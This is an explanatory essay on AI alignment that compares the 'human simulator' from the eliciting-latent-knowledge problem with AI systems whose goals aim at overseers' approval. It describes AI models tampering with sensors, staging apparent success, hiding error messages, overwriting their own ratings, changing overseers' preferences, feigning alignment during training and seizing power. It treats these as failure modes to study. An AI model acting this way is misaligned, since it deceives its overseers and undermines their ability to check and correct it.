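# The human simulator in eliciting latent knowledge as a model of AI systems that aim at approval

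## What eliciting latent knowledge and corrigible alignment mean

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. A model that learns to predict the world may pick up facts that no person can check, and the problem is how to get it to report them truthfully. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), named the problem and gave its standard example. The main obstacle it describes is a model that answers every question with what a human would believe after looking at the evidence, whether or not that belief is true.

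A similar worry applies to goals. An AI system that learns from people's ratings may come to aim at what those people want or at what they would approve of. The terms for describing this problem come from separate work on "corrigible alignment", in which a model's goal refers to something the model has learned about the world.

### The SmartVault

The standard example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond from thieves. It has so many sensors and actuators that its owner can't work out how to operate them, so an AI controls the vault. The AI is built around a predictor, a model that takes in the camera's video and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People watch the predicted videos and judge how good they look. Another model learns to predict these judgments, and the AI then searches for action sequences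 whose predicted videos look good.

The overseers (the people who train, rate and correct an AI system) see only the video and the list of actions. They can follow some action sequences, but many are too complicated, and one of these might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would then show what looks like the diamond on its pedestal, and the overseers would rate the plan highly even though the diamond was gone.

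More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour installing many independent sensors, but they do not want safety to depend on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat all the sensors at once, and an owner who must keep adding cameras to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is already in a bad position.

Their alternative starts from the predictor. Once someone has tampered with the camera, the picture no longer depends on what is in the room. If the predictor still forecasts the picture correctly, something in its internal computation must reflect the tampering. To extract that information, they propose adding a second output to the model, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. A "no" is reason enough to reject a plan, even if nobody understands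 how the theft would have worked.

To train the reporter, the overseers need questions to which they know the answers. They can get these by letting a weak AI run the vault, because its attempts at tampering are clumsy enough for anyone to spot. This produces checkable cases, in which the overseers can tell what really happened. They label these cases, the reporter learns to match the labels, and they hope it will still answer truthfully about plans that no human can follow.

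### Two reporters with the same record

Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the reporter has learned. Christiano and colleagues make the possibilities precise by supposing that both the predictor and the overseers reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables connected by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Given the values of the observed variables, a calculation called inference yields probabilities for all the others.

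The variables in the predictor's net may range from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a particular wire. The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the action sequence, then infers the rest, including the second part of the video. The overseers have a different net with its own variables. They look at both parts of the video and the actions, infer what probably happened, and read the answer off the relevant variables.

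One possible reporter is the direct translator, which computes each variable in the human net from everything the predictor has inferred. Suppose the human net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. The translator finds the point where the diamond is and sets the human variable to the value that describes that place. It then answers the question from the human variables, as an overseer would.

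The human simulator keeps only the first part of the video, the actions, and the predicted second part, and discards whatever else the predictor has inferred. It then runs the human's inference on the video and actions to fill in the human variables, and answers from those variables.

A little notation shows where the two part. Write *v* for the first part of the video, *a* for the actions, *w* for the second part of the video and *z* for the predictor's other variables. Let *Q* stand for the predictor's probabilities, *P* for the human's, and *f* for the function that translates *z* into a human variable *h*. Then the two reporters give these probabilities to an answer *h*:

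- Direct translator: *Q*(*f*(*z*) = *h* | *v*, *a*)
- Human simulator: the sum, over every possible *w*, of *P*(*h* | *v*, *a*, *w*) × *Q*(*w* | *v*, *a*)

The variables *z* do not occur in the second line. For example, a plan might swap the diamond for a perfect fake. The predictor assigns a 99% probability to the swap succeeding and 100% to the camera showing a diamond either way. A person who watched that video would put the chance of a theft at 2%. When asked about theft, the direct translator answers 99%, which Christiano and colleagues describe as what the human should believe, and the human simulator answers 2%, which is what the human would believe.

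In cases people can check, the two reporters give the same answers. They therefore fit the training labels equally well, and the data doesn't determine which one gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error) will find. The human simulator may even score better. People produced the labels by watching videos and drawing conclusions, and the simulator copies that process, so if an overseer labels a case wrongly, it reproduces the mistake while the honest reporter does not. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside, because the problem is hard enough with perfect labels. If training finds the human simulator, the owner still has the original problem, because a plan that fools the person watching the video also gets a reassuring answer from the reporter.

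The weakest part of this picture is the function *f*. Nobody has said in general what it should compute, and Christiano and colleagues concede that they cannot say precisely why it should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's net and the human net both correspond to reality in some way, and that translation goes from the first to the second by way of the world. This is easy to believe for the location of a diamond. It is harder to believe when there is an ontology mismatch, where the model describes the world with different concepts from the ones humans use. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, identifies the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a later contest notice, warns that a search for just any mapping between the two may return the human simulator,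 which translates the observations correctly and infers the rest as a human would.

### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues study the problem by playing a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker responds with a test case, which specifies how the predictor works inside and how the humans label the data. The builder says which reporter ought to emerge in that case, and the breaker describes a bad one that training could produce instead. The builder may then ask for more detail and try to show that the breaker's story contradicts itself. If the story holds up, the builder must make a new proposal.

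The SmartVault argument is one full round. The proposal was to train on easy questions, and the test case was the pair of Bayes nets. The hoped-for reporter was the direct translator, and the bad one was the human simulator. A counterexample here is a conceivable situation in which a training method produces a bad reporter even though everyone followed the method perfectly.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later opened the game to the public, and its *ELK prize results* include a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, for instance answers that are harder to predict or that respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state. The breaker responded with a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that a human would find consistent with the video. Its answers vary a lot but still give no information about the diamond.

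For this argument, the breaker's scenario only has to be a way a predictor could work, even if it is unlikely. Nobody expects a large neural network to be a tidy Bayes net, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. They add that it would be strange for a method to work on messy real models but fail on a clean one. This seems right, though it is only an appeal to plausibility.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives two reasons for holding a training method to this standard. The main one is the fear that a method that works on human-level AI will fail soon afterwards. Anything that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could stop working quickly, perhaps with little warning, and leave no time to invent a replacement. The second reason is practical, since two people can refute a proposal on paper in far less time than it takes to run the experiment. The report also holds that a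 solution should need only a little more computation than training the same model without a reporter.

This standard is limited because a counterexample shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work but doesn't show how often it would fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues accepted that plain training on easy questions might produce honest reporters in real systems. They were also unsure whether a worst-case solution exists; in 2021 Christiano put the chance at perhaps 50%.

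### Questions with clear answers

The breaker also has a burden of proof and must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it has the information to know this. A debatable answer to an unclear question is not enough. A case where a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off meets this standard. A case where the thief replaces the diamond's atoms with fresh carbon atoms, one at a time over many years, does not, because people could disagree about whether a theft took place.

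Christiano and colleagues call this restricted problem "narrow" elicitation. It covers questions that already mean something to the overseers and whose answers would be clear to anyone who understood the situation. In one of their border cases, the overseers think miasma causes influenza, while the model's account involves viruses. A question about miasma then has no clear answer, so a breaker cannot win by using it. In another, an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch. Narrow elicitation need not settle whether the result counts as a strawberry, but it should still reveal that it did not grow on a plant.

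The strawberry case indicates that they want to know the history behind an appearance. When a video shows people living happily, the overseers' simple explanation is that the people are well and the camera is working. But the same video could come from a camera pointed at a moving picture, or it could show actors, or people with tiny computers controlling their neurons. The reporter only has to avoid asserting the simple explanation when it is false. It doesn't have to explain how any of these situations came about.

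Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that answers to such modest questions would be enough to make a powerful AI safe. If AI systems keep people safe and leave them room to grow wiser, people can put off the hard questions about what they ultimately want. This argument depends on the explicit assumption that an AI can keep humans safe fairly easily, even while it pursues complex plans to gain influence on their behalf. Readers who doubt that assumption will find narrow elicitation less reassuring, although the research problem stays the same.

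The restriction also excludes a model's motives. The questions are about diamonds and cameras, and Christiano and colleagues list the concepts of agency and corrigibility among the topics they do not address. Another line of work addresses what a model aims at.

### Copying an objective or referring to it

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider what happens when training produces a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. They distinguish the base objective, which is the criterion that training uses to select the model (such as a reward for good behaviour), from the "mesa-objective", which is the model's own objective and which it uses to choose between possible actions.

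A model can learn a different goal from the intended one without anyone noticing. For example, suppose a model learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and its behavior in training is consistent with both. Testing it in a maze with a blue door and some red furniture would show the difference.

If training becomes varied enough to weed out such mistakes, the model behaves just as the base objective requires. It must then have learned the base objective, and Hubinger and colleagues distinguish three ways this could happen.

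In internal alignment, training adjusts the model's own objective until it matches the base objective. The model carries a copy.

In corrigible alignment, information about the base objective becomes part of what the model knows about the world, and the model's own objective changes to "point to" that information rather than contain a copy of it.

In deceptive alignment, the model has the same information but a different objective. It pursues the base objective only because training would modify it if it performed badly. The paper illustrates this with a small grid that has two marked corners, A and B. Training rewards the model for reaching A, but the model's own objective is to reach B. The model will run five times, and training can change it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training corrects it and it reaches B only once, but if it goes to A on the first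 two runs, it can reach B on the remaining three. This calculation assumes that the model's objective includes later runs, and that the model can predict what training selects for and expects training to stop modifying it.

An internally aligned model has its own copy of the objective. The copy must be complete, and new information about the objective gives the model no reason to change its goal. A corrigibly aligned model's goal refers to the objective, parts of which the model can learn from its surroundings. Its goal may therefore take fewer bits to specify, but the model has to spend time learning. When its understanding of the objective changes, what it pursues changes too.

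The word "corrigible" is confusing here. In an older sense, which Hubinger and colleagues also mention, an AI system is corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' efforts to correct it. Corrigible alignment describes the form of a goal, and a model whose goal refers to the wrong thing could have that form and still resist correction. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a corrigibly aligned model is corrigible with respect to the base objective, "though not necessarily the programmer's intentions".

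Hubinger explains the three cases in a later talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, with a comparison he owes to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. In it, the Christian God is looking for humans who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he already has God's values. Martin Luther does not start out with those values, but he wants to follow the Bible, so he studies it closely and obeys it. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but he obeys because he is afraid of hell. All three do what the Bible requires, so God could not tell them apart by watching them.

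### What the goal refers to

Only Luther's case matters for what follows, and the same talk outlines how training might produce him. Early on, a model follows rough rules. For example, a model trained to collect gold coins may have a crude coin detector and pursue whatever triggers it. Meanwhile, its world model improves until it represents what the trainers want better than the detector does. Training can then improve performance by dropping the detector and connecting the model's choices to that better representation. This connection is a pointer, the part of a model's goal that specifies what in its world model to pursue.

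A pointer can pick out the wrong thing. Hubinger compares the model to a duckling that must learn to care about its mother. The rule "the first thing you see after hatching" is simple and usually works, but it fails for a duckling raised by a person. For an AI system, he lists several candidate targets: whatever this computer encodes, whatever this human says, whatever the human in that chair says, and whatever Bob, the head of the company, says. These may all coincide during training. When an audience member asked whether the reward signal would be an easier target, Hubinger answered that "the reward signal" is ambiguous too, since it could mean the mathematical value of a function or the state of some transistors, and that the simplest target would presumably be something about humans.

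"Something about humans" could still mean many things. The talk opens with another comparison, from Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the ELK report. A child inherits a large business and must hire someone to run it. Some candidates are saints, who want to help. Some are schemers, who want the business for their own ends and correspond to Pascal. Others are sycophants, who want the child to be pleased and the business to look healthy to the child. A sycophant has no hidden plan. His goal refers to the child as much as the saint's does, but to a different fact about the child.

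Knowing that a model is a Luther (corrigibly aligned) therefore doesn't settle much. Its goal may contain a pointer to intent, which refers to what the overseers mean to bring about, or a pointer to approval, which refers to what they would believe to be good, or rate highly, given what they can see. It remains unclear which pointer such a model's goal would contain, and whether any training method could determine this.

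## How aiming at approval resembles simulating a human

A model whose goal contains a pointer to approval evaluates a plan much as the human simulator answers a question. Both start from a good prediction of what will happen, keep only the part people would see, and work out what those people would conclude. This comparison is an inference from definitions in two separate lines of work. Neither has established it as a result, and it holds better in some respects than in others.

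### Scoring a plan by the world or by the verdict

In the SmartVault notation, *z* stood for whatever the predictor had inferred beyond the video. Here, *z* is the whole state of the world that the model predicts, and *Q*(*z* | *a*) is the probability the model assigns to that state if it carries out plan *a*. Let *o*(*z*) be what the overseers would see of the state, and let *m* be their intentions. The function *F*(*z*, *m*) measures how well the state fits those intentions, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

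The overseers cannot compute *F*(*z*, *m*) directly, because they don't have *z*. They see an observation *o*, form a belief *P*(*z′* | *o*) about which state *z′* they are in, and judge by that belief. Their verdict is

*V*(*o*) = the sum, over every possible *z′*, of *P*(*z′* | *o*) × *F*(*z′*, *m*)

The two pointers then give a plan these scores:

- Pointer to intent: the sum, over every possible *z*, of *Q*(*z* | *a*) × *F*(*z*, *m*)
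- Pointer to approval: the sum, over every possible *z*, of *Q*(*z* | *a*) × *V*(*o*(*z*))

The approval score has the same form as the human simulator's formula, and any feature of *z* that doesn't affect *o*(*z*) has no effect on the score.

In a checkable case, every state the overseers still consider possible fits their intentions exactly as well as the real one does, so *V*(*o*(*z*)) equals *F*(*z*, *m*). If a plan can lead only to checkable states, the two sums are equal because their corresponding terms are equal. In other cases, the verdict can be far from the truth. The direct translator and the human simulator agree in checkable cases for the same reason.

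What the overseers see has to mean what they can understand, which may be much less than the data they receive. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that streams data from its camera and its lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) to a human operator. The drone's AI receives the same data, but the operator can't interpret the lidar's clouds of points, so the AI may know far more than the operator about the shapes of nearby objects. Giving overseers more data that they can't interpret would not make a case checkable.

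The nearest published counterpart to these two scores comes from work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outcomes and an algorithm infers from their choices what to reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *G*, the true value of a sequence of states, from *G*<sub>obs</sub>, the value a human would expect after seeing only the observations. The paper shows that when each state always produces the same observation, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns *G*<sub>obs</sub>, up to a constant. A policy that is optimal by this standard maximises *J*<sub>obs</sub>, the average of *G*<sub>obs</sub>, but may do badly on *J*, the average of *G*.

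This result is about what training rewards when people also judge cases they can't check, and it leaves open what a trained model's own goal refers to. If the base objective is *J*<sub>obs</sub>, a model that is corrigibly aligned with it, in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, has a pointer to approval even if nothing went wrong in training. If the overseers rate only checkable cases, *J* and *J*<sub>obs</sub> coincide throughout training, and a pointer to either would fit the training data.

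### An honest plan and a staged one

Suppose a model is choosing between two plans. Plan A openly attempts the task and succeeds with probability 0.90, and everyone can see if it fails. Plan B leaves the task undone but tries to make it look done, which works with probability 0.99. Let *F* be 1 if the task is done and 0 if it isn't, and assume that the overseers believe what they see.

A pointer to intent scores plan A at 0.90 and plan B at 0. A pointer to approval also scores plan A at 0.90, because success earns a verdict of 1 and failure a verdict of 0, but it scores plan B at 0.99. A model with the first goal therefore does the task, while a model with the second makes it look done. If a model has only ever had plans like A to choose from, we can't tell from its record which goal it has.

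Suspicion alone would not help the overseers much. Suppose they know that staging happens, and believe that a task that looks done has only probability *q* of being done. The two results look alike, so the overseers discount both equally. The scores for approval fall to 0.90*q* and 0.99*q*, and plan B still scores higher for any *q* above zero.

An overseer who knew the model had followed plan B would give a verdict of 0 however good the result looked. Lang and colleagues discuss the extreme case of such knowledge, in which the human knows the model's exact policy and reasons perfectly about the environment. *J*<sub>obs</sub> then equals *J*, even if the human observes nothing. They call this case unrealistic, and the SmartVault illustrates why, because its overseers have the full list of actions but can't understand it.

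Their own example is close to plan B. An AI assistant installs graphics software by running commands, and it can hide error messages by redirecting them to a system file that discards its input. When no error appears, the user can't tell whether the assistant left the system untouched or hid the message from a failed installation. If the user optimistically assumes that nothing was hidden, RLHF teaches the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation", meaning that the average amount by which the human overestimates the result is higher under the learned policy than under the truly best one. That average is 0 with plan A and 0.99 with plan B.

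Aiming at approval can cause failures other than deception. Lang and colleagues prove, again for the case where the state fully determines the observations, that a policy which maximises *J*<sub>obs</sub> but falls short of the true optimum must show deceptive inflation, "overjustification", or both. Overjustification means doing worse at the real task in order to make a good impression. In their example, the assistant clutters its output with overly detailed logs.

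The same thing can happen in the choice between plans. Suppose a quiet plan succeeds with probability 0.95, but overseers can see so little of it that they always put its chance of success at 0.5. A system with a pointer to intent prefers the quiet plan to plan A. A system with a pointer to approval gives the quiet plan 0.5 and chooses plan A, which is more visible but five percentage points less likely to succeed. Nobody believes anything false about plan A, so an overseer looking for lies would find none. The human simulator has the equivalent fault, because it answers 50% if someone asks whether the quiet plan worked.

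### Four possible targets

So far, "approval" has meant the verdict that overseers would reach from what they see. A goal could also refer to the rating they actually give, or to informed approval, the verdict they would reach if they knew every relevant fact the model knows. Two more plans show how these targets differ from one another and from intent.

In Plan C, the model leaves the task visibly undone and overwrites the stored rating with a top mark, which works with probability 0.98. In Plan D, the model also leaves the task visibly undone, but persuades the overseers that they no longer want it done. This works with probability 0.95, and they stand by their new view even after learning how the model changed their minds. The last column uses the overseers' intentions when they set the task.

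| Plan | Rating given | Approval of what is seen | Informed approval | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: does the task openly | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B: stages success | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| C: overwrites the rating | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: changes the overseers' minds | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

A model that aims at high ratings can get them without satisfying anyone. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI called Cakey that is rewarded in training for making delicious cakes, which people rate from 1 to 10. Once it is intelligent enough, Cakey seizes power and forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 forever, whatever they privately think of them.

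An AI system that aims at people's approval of what they see is the counterpart of the human simulator. In this report, "pointer to approval" will usually mean that kind of approval as a target. Aiming at it isn't always a mistake, since some researchers would build agents to follow approval on purpose.

Staging a result would not win informed approval, because the overseers would know that the task was undone. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which starts from the same contrast between direct translator and human simulator, proposes a training method that aims at something close to informed approval. A language model is trained under several levels of oversight quality and told which level applies. In deployment, it should then draw on its knowledge of how an "ideal" evaluator would judge. This extrapolation is difficult because no actual evaluator can supply examples at that level.

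Plan D shows why even informed approval can differ from intent, depending on whose approval counts. When Christiano and colleagues sketch how honest answers could guide a powerful AI, they want to separate the people who evaluate a possible future from the people who live in it, so that the AI would gain nothing by manipulating the people in that future. Without this separation, an AI can earn informed approval by changing what people approve of. If today's overseers instead judge plan D with all the facts, its informed approval drops to 0 too.

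### Wrong facts and wrong goals

A model that chooses plan B may have the right goal but apply it to the wrong facts. In that case, it works out what a human would believe about each state it predicts and checks that belief against the overseers' intentions. Alternatively, the model may use the right facts but aim at approval itself, so that it judges the true state by whether it includes a favourable verdict.

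These errors produce identical scores in the formulas because *V* is defined as a human belief checked against intentions. Real verdicts can also depend on how the work is presented. If overseers rate work higher when it comes with a confident summary, a model that aims at approval has a reason to write one, but a model that merely has its facts wrong does not.

The errors also need different remedies. Suppose an engineer replaces the simulated human beliefs with a direct translation of the predictor's latent knowledge. The model with the wrong facts now correctly predicts that plan B leaves the task undone, and switches to plan A. The model that aims at approval already had this information, and it can use accurate information about a result's flaws to choose which ones to hide.

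Strictly speaking, only the error about facts is the ELK failure. A model could have a perfectly honest reporter, which answers that plan B leaves the task undone, and still have a goal that refers to approval. The reporter would be useful because the overseers would see its answers and rate plan B lower, but it wouldn't change the model's goal.

The error about facts could also arise in an early proposal for carrying values from one world model to another. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) considers an agent that has a utility function *U* defined on the states of an old model and then adopts a new model. He looks for a map *φ* from each new state to a probability distribution over old ones, so that the agent can score new states by applying *φ* and then *U*. The map should let either model simulate the other, and both models should make similar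 predictions about sensory data.

Christiano and colleagues object that De Blanc's criterion can fail when someone tampers with the sensors. Suppose the world is in state X, but the tampering makes it look to a human like state Y. The map that does best by the criterion sends X to Y, because this reproduces exactly how the human model expects the world to behave. Even an entirely correct utility function will then score a theft as if the diamond were safe. They add that De Blanc would probably not be surprised, since he didn't claim to solve the worst case.

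Christiano and colleagues say that solving ELK could be a major step towards inner alignment, the problem of making a trained model's own objective match the one it was trained on. They argue this because ELK and deceptive alignment both require a regulariser (an addition to training) that favours an honest policy over another policy with the same loss. They also warn that their wider plan, even if carried out perfectly, could produce a model that behaves well in training and seeks power afterwards. They have "very little idea" how hard ELK will be for models that themselves optimise. This case might be easy once the problem of mismatched concepts is solved, or it might contain most of the difficulty.

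Christiano and colleagues leave the concept of corrigibility aside, and their hope about deceptive alignment concerns Pascal, the deceptively aligned model. A Luther model with a pointer to approval is a different case, but like Pascal, it does as well in training as the model the overseers want. This similarity makes it reasonable to try ELK methods on pointers, though Christiano and colleagues do not argue that the methods would work on them.

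### The pointers problem

The function *F* depends on an unstated assumption that a state of the world determines how well it fits what people want. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth asks when this is true. People care about things like trees and other people's happiness, which they infer from their senses rather than observe directly. In statistical terms, these are latent variables in a person's world model. People also care about the actual state of these things, not just their own estimate of it. The pointers problem is to say what these variables correspond to in the world or in another world model.

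In Wentworth's opening example, an AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. People rank that world as highly as one without a genocide if the pictures don't show it, but they rank it low if the pictures show mass graves in the news. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news, in which case, in the notation above, it would then have learned *V* when people meant *F*.

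Wentworth argues that having people rank the AI's actions instead of pictures wouldn't fix the problem either, because people can't compute all the consequences of an action and their models of the world may be wrong. Some actions may not even fit their concepts, just as a premodern thinker would have had no concept of genetic engineering.

Some values depend on concepts that refer to nothing. If someone values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, no state of the world settles whether that value is satisfied. A model that aims at the person's intent then has no target, but one that aims at their approval still does, because a person who sees some evidence will reach some verdict about the ghosts. This gives approval an advantage as a target for a model to learn. The advantage is probably small for ordinary tasks, which involve things that exist, such as diamonds, and ELK in its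 narrow form leaves out questions about things that don't.

Christiano and colleagues consider the pointers problem essentially equivalent to their problem of matching a model's concepts to human ones. *Natural Latents* (2025) makes progress on part of it by giving conditions under which one agent's latent variables are guaranteed to be a function of another's, even if the two agents organise their models differently. The guarantee still holds if there are small errors in the conditions. Where it applies, the translation *f* that Christiano and colleagues had to assume does exist. But a model with a perfect translation could still have a goal that refers to the overseers' verdict.

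In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Abram Demski separates several problems that go by this name. One, "compressed pointers", is how to give a system a small amount of information that picks out human values, so that it goes on to learn them. Such a system would aim to cooperate with people before it knew much about them, which is close to corrigible alignment.

Another problem is that of "amplified values". People lack the processing power to evaluate whole worlds, so someone has to say what it would mean for them to judge better. One proposal Demski lists uses the outcome of an idealised debate with human judges, and another uses what people would think if they were somewhat smarter, knew more and had grown up together for longer. Informed approval could therefore mean several different targets, and the approval of people who have been told the facts is only the simplest.

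Demski also describes how a mismatch between human and AI ontologies could lead an AI to aim at approval. Suppose people can only understand depression as a single condition, while an AI's world model contains many interacting symptoms and no variable for depression. In trying to help, the AI might adopt the goal of convincing people that depression has been cured, which Demski names as an outcome to avoid. It would aim at people's belief because its world model can represent that belief but not depression as they understand it.

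His remedy is for the people who want help to look for a robust correlation between the AI's estimate of depression and the true value, as their own model of the world defines it. Correlation with their own estimate would be the wrong standard, because the AI could achieve it by fooling them. People can reasonably trust an estimate over their own, as they might trust a psychiatrist whose new theory of depression had won a Nobel Prize and led to better treatments. This is a good account of what a pointer to intent would be when people and the AI don't share concepts. But in practice, people can only apply the standard by forming beliefs about the AI, and an AI could influence those beliefs too.

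Demski argues in a comment that methods which evaluate only a model's outputs can't distinguish a model that has internalised the intended concept from one that models the feedback process. Friedl and colleagues prove a version of this for question answering. If a training strategy doesn't distinguish between agents that perform optimally under every change in their environment, it may produce one that simulates the evaluation, even if every evaluation during training is correct. Their theorem covers honesty about beliefs, while Demski's informal argument also applies to goals.

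### Where the comparison breaks down

One difference between reporters and goals that affects whether an ELK method carries over is that intentions are facts about the overseers. The direct translator needs human concepts, but it doesn't need to know how a person draws conclusions from a video, and its formula doesn't include the human's probabilities *P*. A pointer to intent includes *m*, so an AI system can't use it without some model of the people whose intentions these are. Pointers to intent and to approval therefore both require knowledge of the overseers, and a method that works by penalizing such knowledge would penalize both.

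The content of *m* is also hard to learn. Wentworth points out that even a perfectly rational person acts on estimates, so we can't learn from their behaviour how they value things their choices don't affect, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet. Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because a learner can fit the same behaviour with the sign of the utility function reversed.

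Lang and colleagues find a related limit even when the learning algorithm knows exactly what the human believes. Any change in the human's values that averages to zero under those beliefs, for every observation, leaves the feedback unchanged. Suppose that whenever a task looks done, the human thinks the success is equally likely to be real or staged. Valuing real success at 1 and staged success at 0 gives an average of 0.5, and so does the reverse. The feedback can't show which the human values unless the human sometimes sees something that shifts the odds. In some settings the observations remove this ambiguity completely, and in others enough remains to allow arbitrarily bad results.

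A model can therefore aim at intent and still be wrong about what was intended, but it has a reason to correct its estimate of *m* as it learns more. If the model aims at approval instead, a better estimate of *m* only helps it predict the verdict.

The other difference is that a goal selects plans. A reporter answers questions about whatever plan it is given, and in the SmartVault a separate search chooses the plans, whereas a model with a goal searches for plans itself. Suppose that only one plan in a million resembles plan B. A plan drawn at random would almost never show which pointer the model has, but a model that searches for the highest approval would choose the one like plan B, because 0.99 is higher than 0.90. Plans that are rare among all possible plans can therefore be common among the chosen ones. Demski treats this as the background to the whole pointers problem, saying that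 optimising an approximate measure of value almost never gives good results unless the approximation is very close.

The difference is partly one of degree, since a dishonest reporter also lets the SmartVault's search settle on tampering. But the reporter itself has no incentive to favor any plan. A model that aims at approval has an incentive to steer towards work that its overseers can't check, and so to create cases in which the two targets diverge.

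Even a pointer to intent can go wrong in this way if it refers to whatever the overseers will intend later. Plan D would then be an easy way to succeed. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading, in which the AI makes human values easier to satisfy instead of satisfying them. The AI could serve only the person's current intentions, but its goal would then shift whenever the person changes. Fixing the goal when someone switches the AI on avoids this, but the AI might then manipulate that person's later self or resist being shut down.

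Another proposal, which Demski tentatively credits to Armstrong, removes the causal routes for manipulation from the AI's model before it plans. Demski doubts that anyone can identify those routes. He also objects that the resulting plans may make no sense in the real world. Suppose Sally, who built the AI, is in a room with Ben, and the two are equally easy to influence. The AI plans as though Sally could not be influenced, so it expects them to react differently to the same remark when they will react alike. A reporter avoids this difficulty because, for a given plan, its answer about the diamond does not change where the diamond is.

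## Training only on cases that overseers can judge

The simplest way to try to avoid the human simulator is to train the model only on cases that overseers can check, and hope that it stays honest in the rest. The same approach can be applied to a model's goals. Overseers rate its work only in cases they can judge, and hope that a model that serves their intentions there will also serve them elsewhere.

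Christiano and colleagues reject this plan for reporters because the human simulator fits the training data as well as the direct translator does. They don't apply this argument to goals, but it carries over because the pointers to intent and to approval also agree in cases that overseers can judge. A model would earn equally good ratings with either pointer, so the training data doesn't favour one over the other.

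Even when two solutions fit the training data equally well, training may be more likely to find one than the other because of its inductive bias, which is its tendency to favour some solutions. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* includes an example from Ajeya Cotra in which a model learns to sort shapes into two classes. The classes differ in both colour and shape, so the model could learn to sort by either. Swapping the colours shows that the model has learned to sort by colour, and this happens every time.

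It is unclear whether this bias favors intent or approval. Going by the formulas, it should favor intent, since *V* contains everything in *F* plus a model of how overseers draw conclusions from evidence. But a pointer only has to pick out something that the world model already represents. Human writing contains many verdicts, but a model trained on it has to infer many of the intentions behind them. The model may therefore represent what people would say about a piece of work more clearly than what they wanted from it, which would make the pointer to approval easier for training to find.

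The plan is also harder to carry out when training a model's goals. In the SmartVault, a weak AI runs the vault and the reporter only answers questions about the result. But a model that acts decides for itself what to do, so its overseers need tasks in which they would notice every kind of staging it could attempt, as well as recognise honest work. A sum with a known answer meets this condition, but a request to tidy a large database probably doesn't, because the overseers might see a tidy database and miss the records that the model deleted to make it look that way. As models become more capable, fewer tasks will qualify.

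### When the ratings contain mistakes

Real overseers sometimes rate a case wrongly while feeling sure of it. Such mistakes break the tie in favour of approval.

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains why. Suppose an AI's task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal. To teach it what counts, one person places various objects on the pedestal, and an observer presses a button whenever she sees what looks like a strawberry there. A causal chain runs from the strawberry farm to the strawberry on the pedestal, to the observer's belief that it is a strawberry, and to the pressure on the button. The AI should aim at the strawberry on the pedestal, but other links in the chain also separate the positive examples from the negative ones.

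Concepts closer to the button in the causal chain predict the labels better. If a realistic plastic strawberry gets into the training examples and the observer presses the button, the concept "strawberry" gives the wrong label, while "whatever makes her think of a strawberry" gives the right one. If she slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, only "whatever presses the button" gives the right label. The fruit corresponds to what overseers intend, her belief to their approval of what they see, and the button to the rating they give.

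Suppose the overseers rate 10,000 finished tasks. In 10 of them, staging misleads the overseers into confidently giving a top mark to work that nobody did. They rate the other 9,990 correctly. A pointer to approval fits all 10,000 ratings, while a pointer to intent fits only the 9,990 correct ones.

Whether those 10 ratings decide the outcome depends on how strongly training favoured intent to begin with. We can put a number on this for an idealised learner, which weighs how well a hypothesis predicts the labels against how probable it was beforehand. Let the intent hypothesis allow for mistakes by giving a probability of 0.999 to the rating it expects. Its cost in bits is then

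9,990 × log₂(1/0.999) + 10 × log₂(1/0.001) ≈ 14 + 100 = 114

The approval hypothesis predicts every rating, so encoding the ratings under it takes almost no bits. The learner will settle on intent only if its prior probability for intent was more than 2¹¹⁴ times its prior for approval, which is roughly the case if approval takes over 114 more bits to describe than intent. With a million ratings and the same error rate, the figure rises to about 11,400 bits. More data makes the problem worse unless the overseers also become more accurate. A neural network faces the same kind of trade-off, although it is not an idealised learner.

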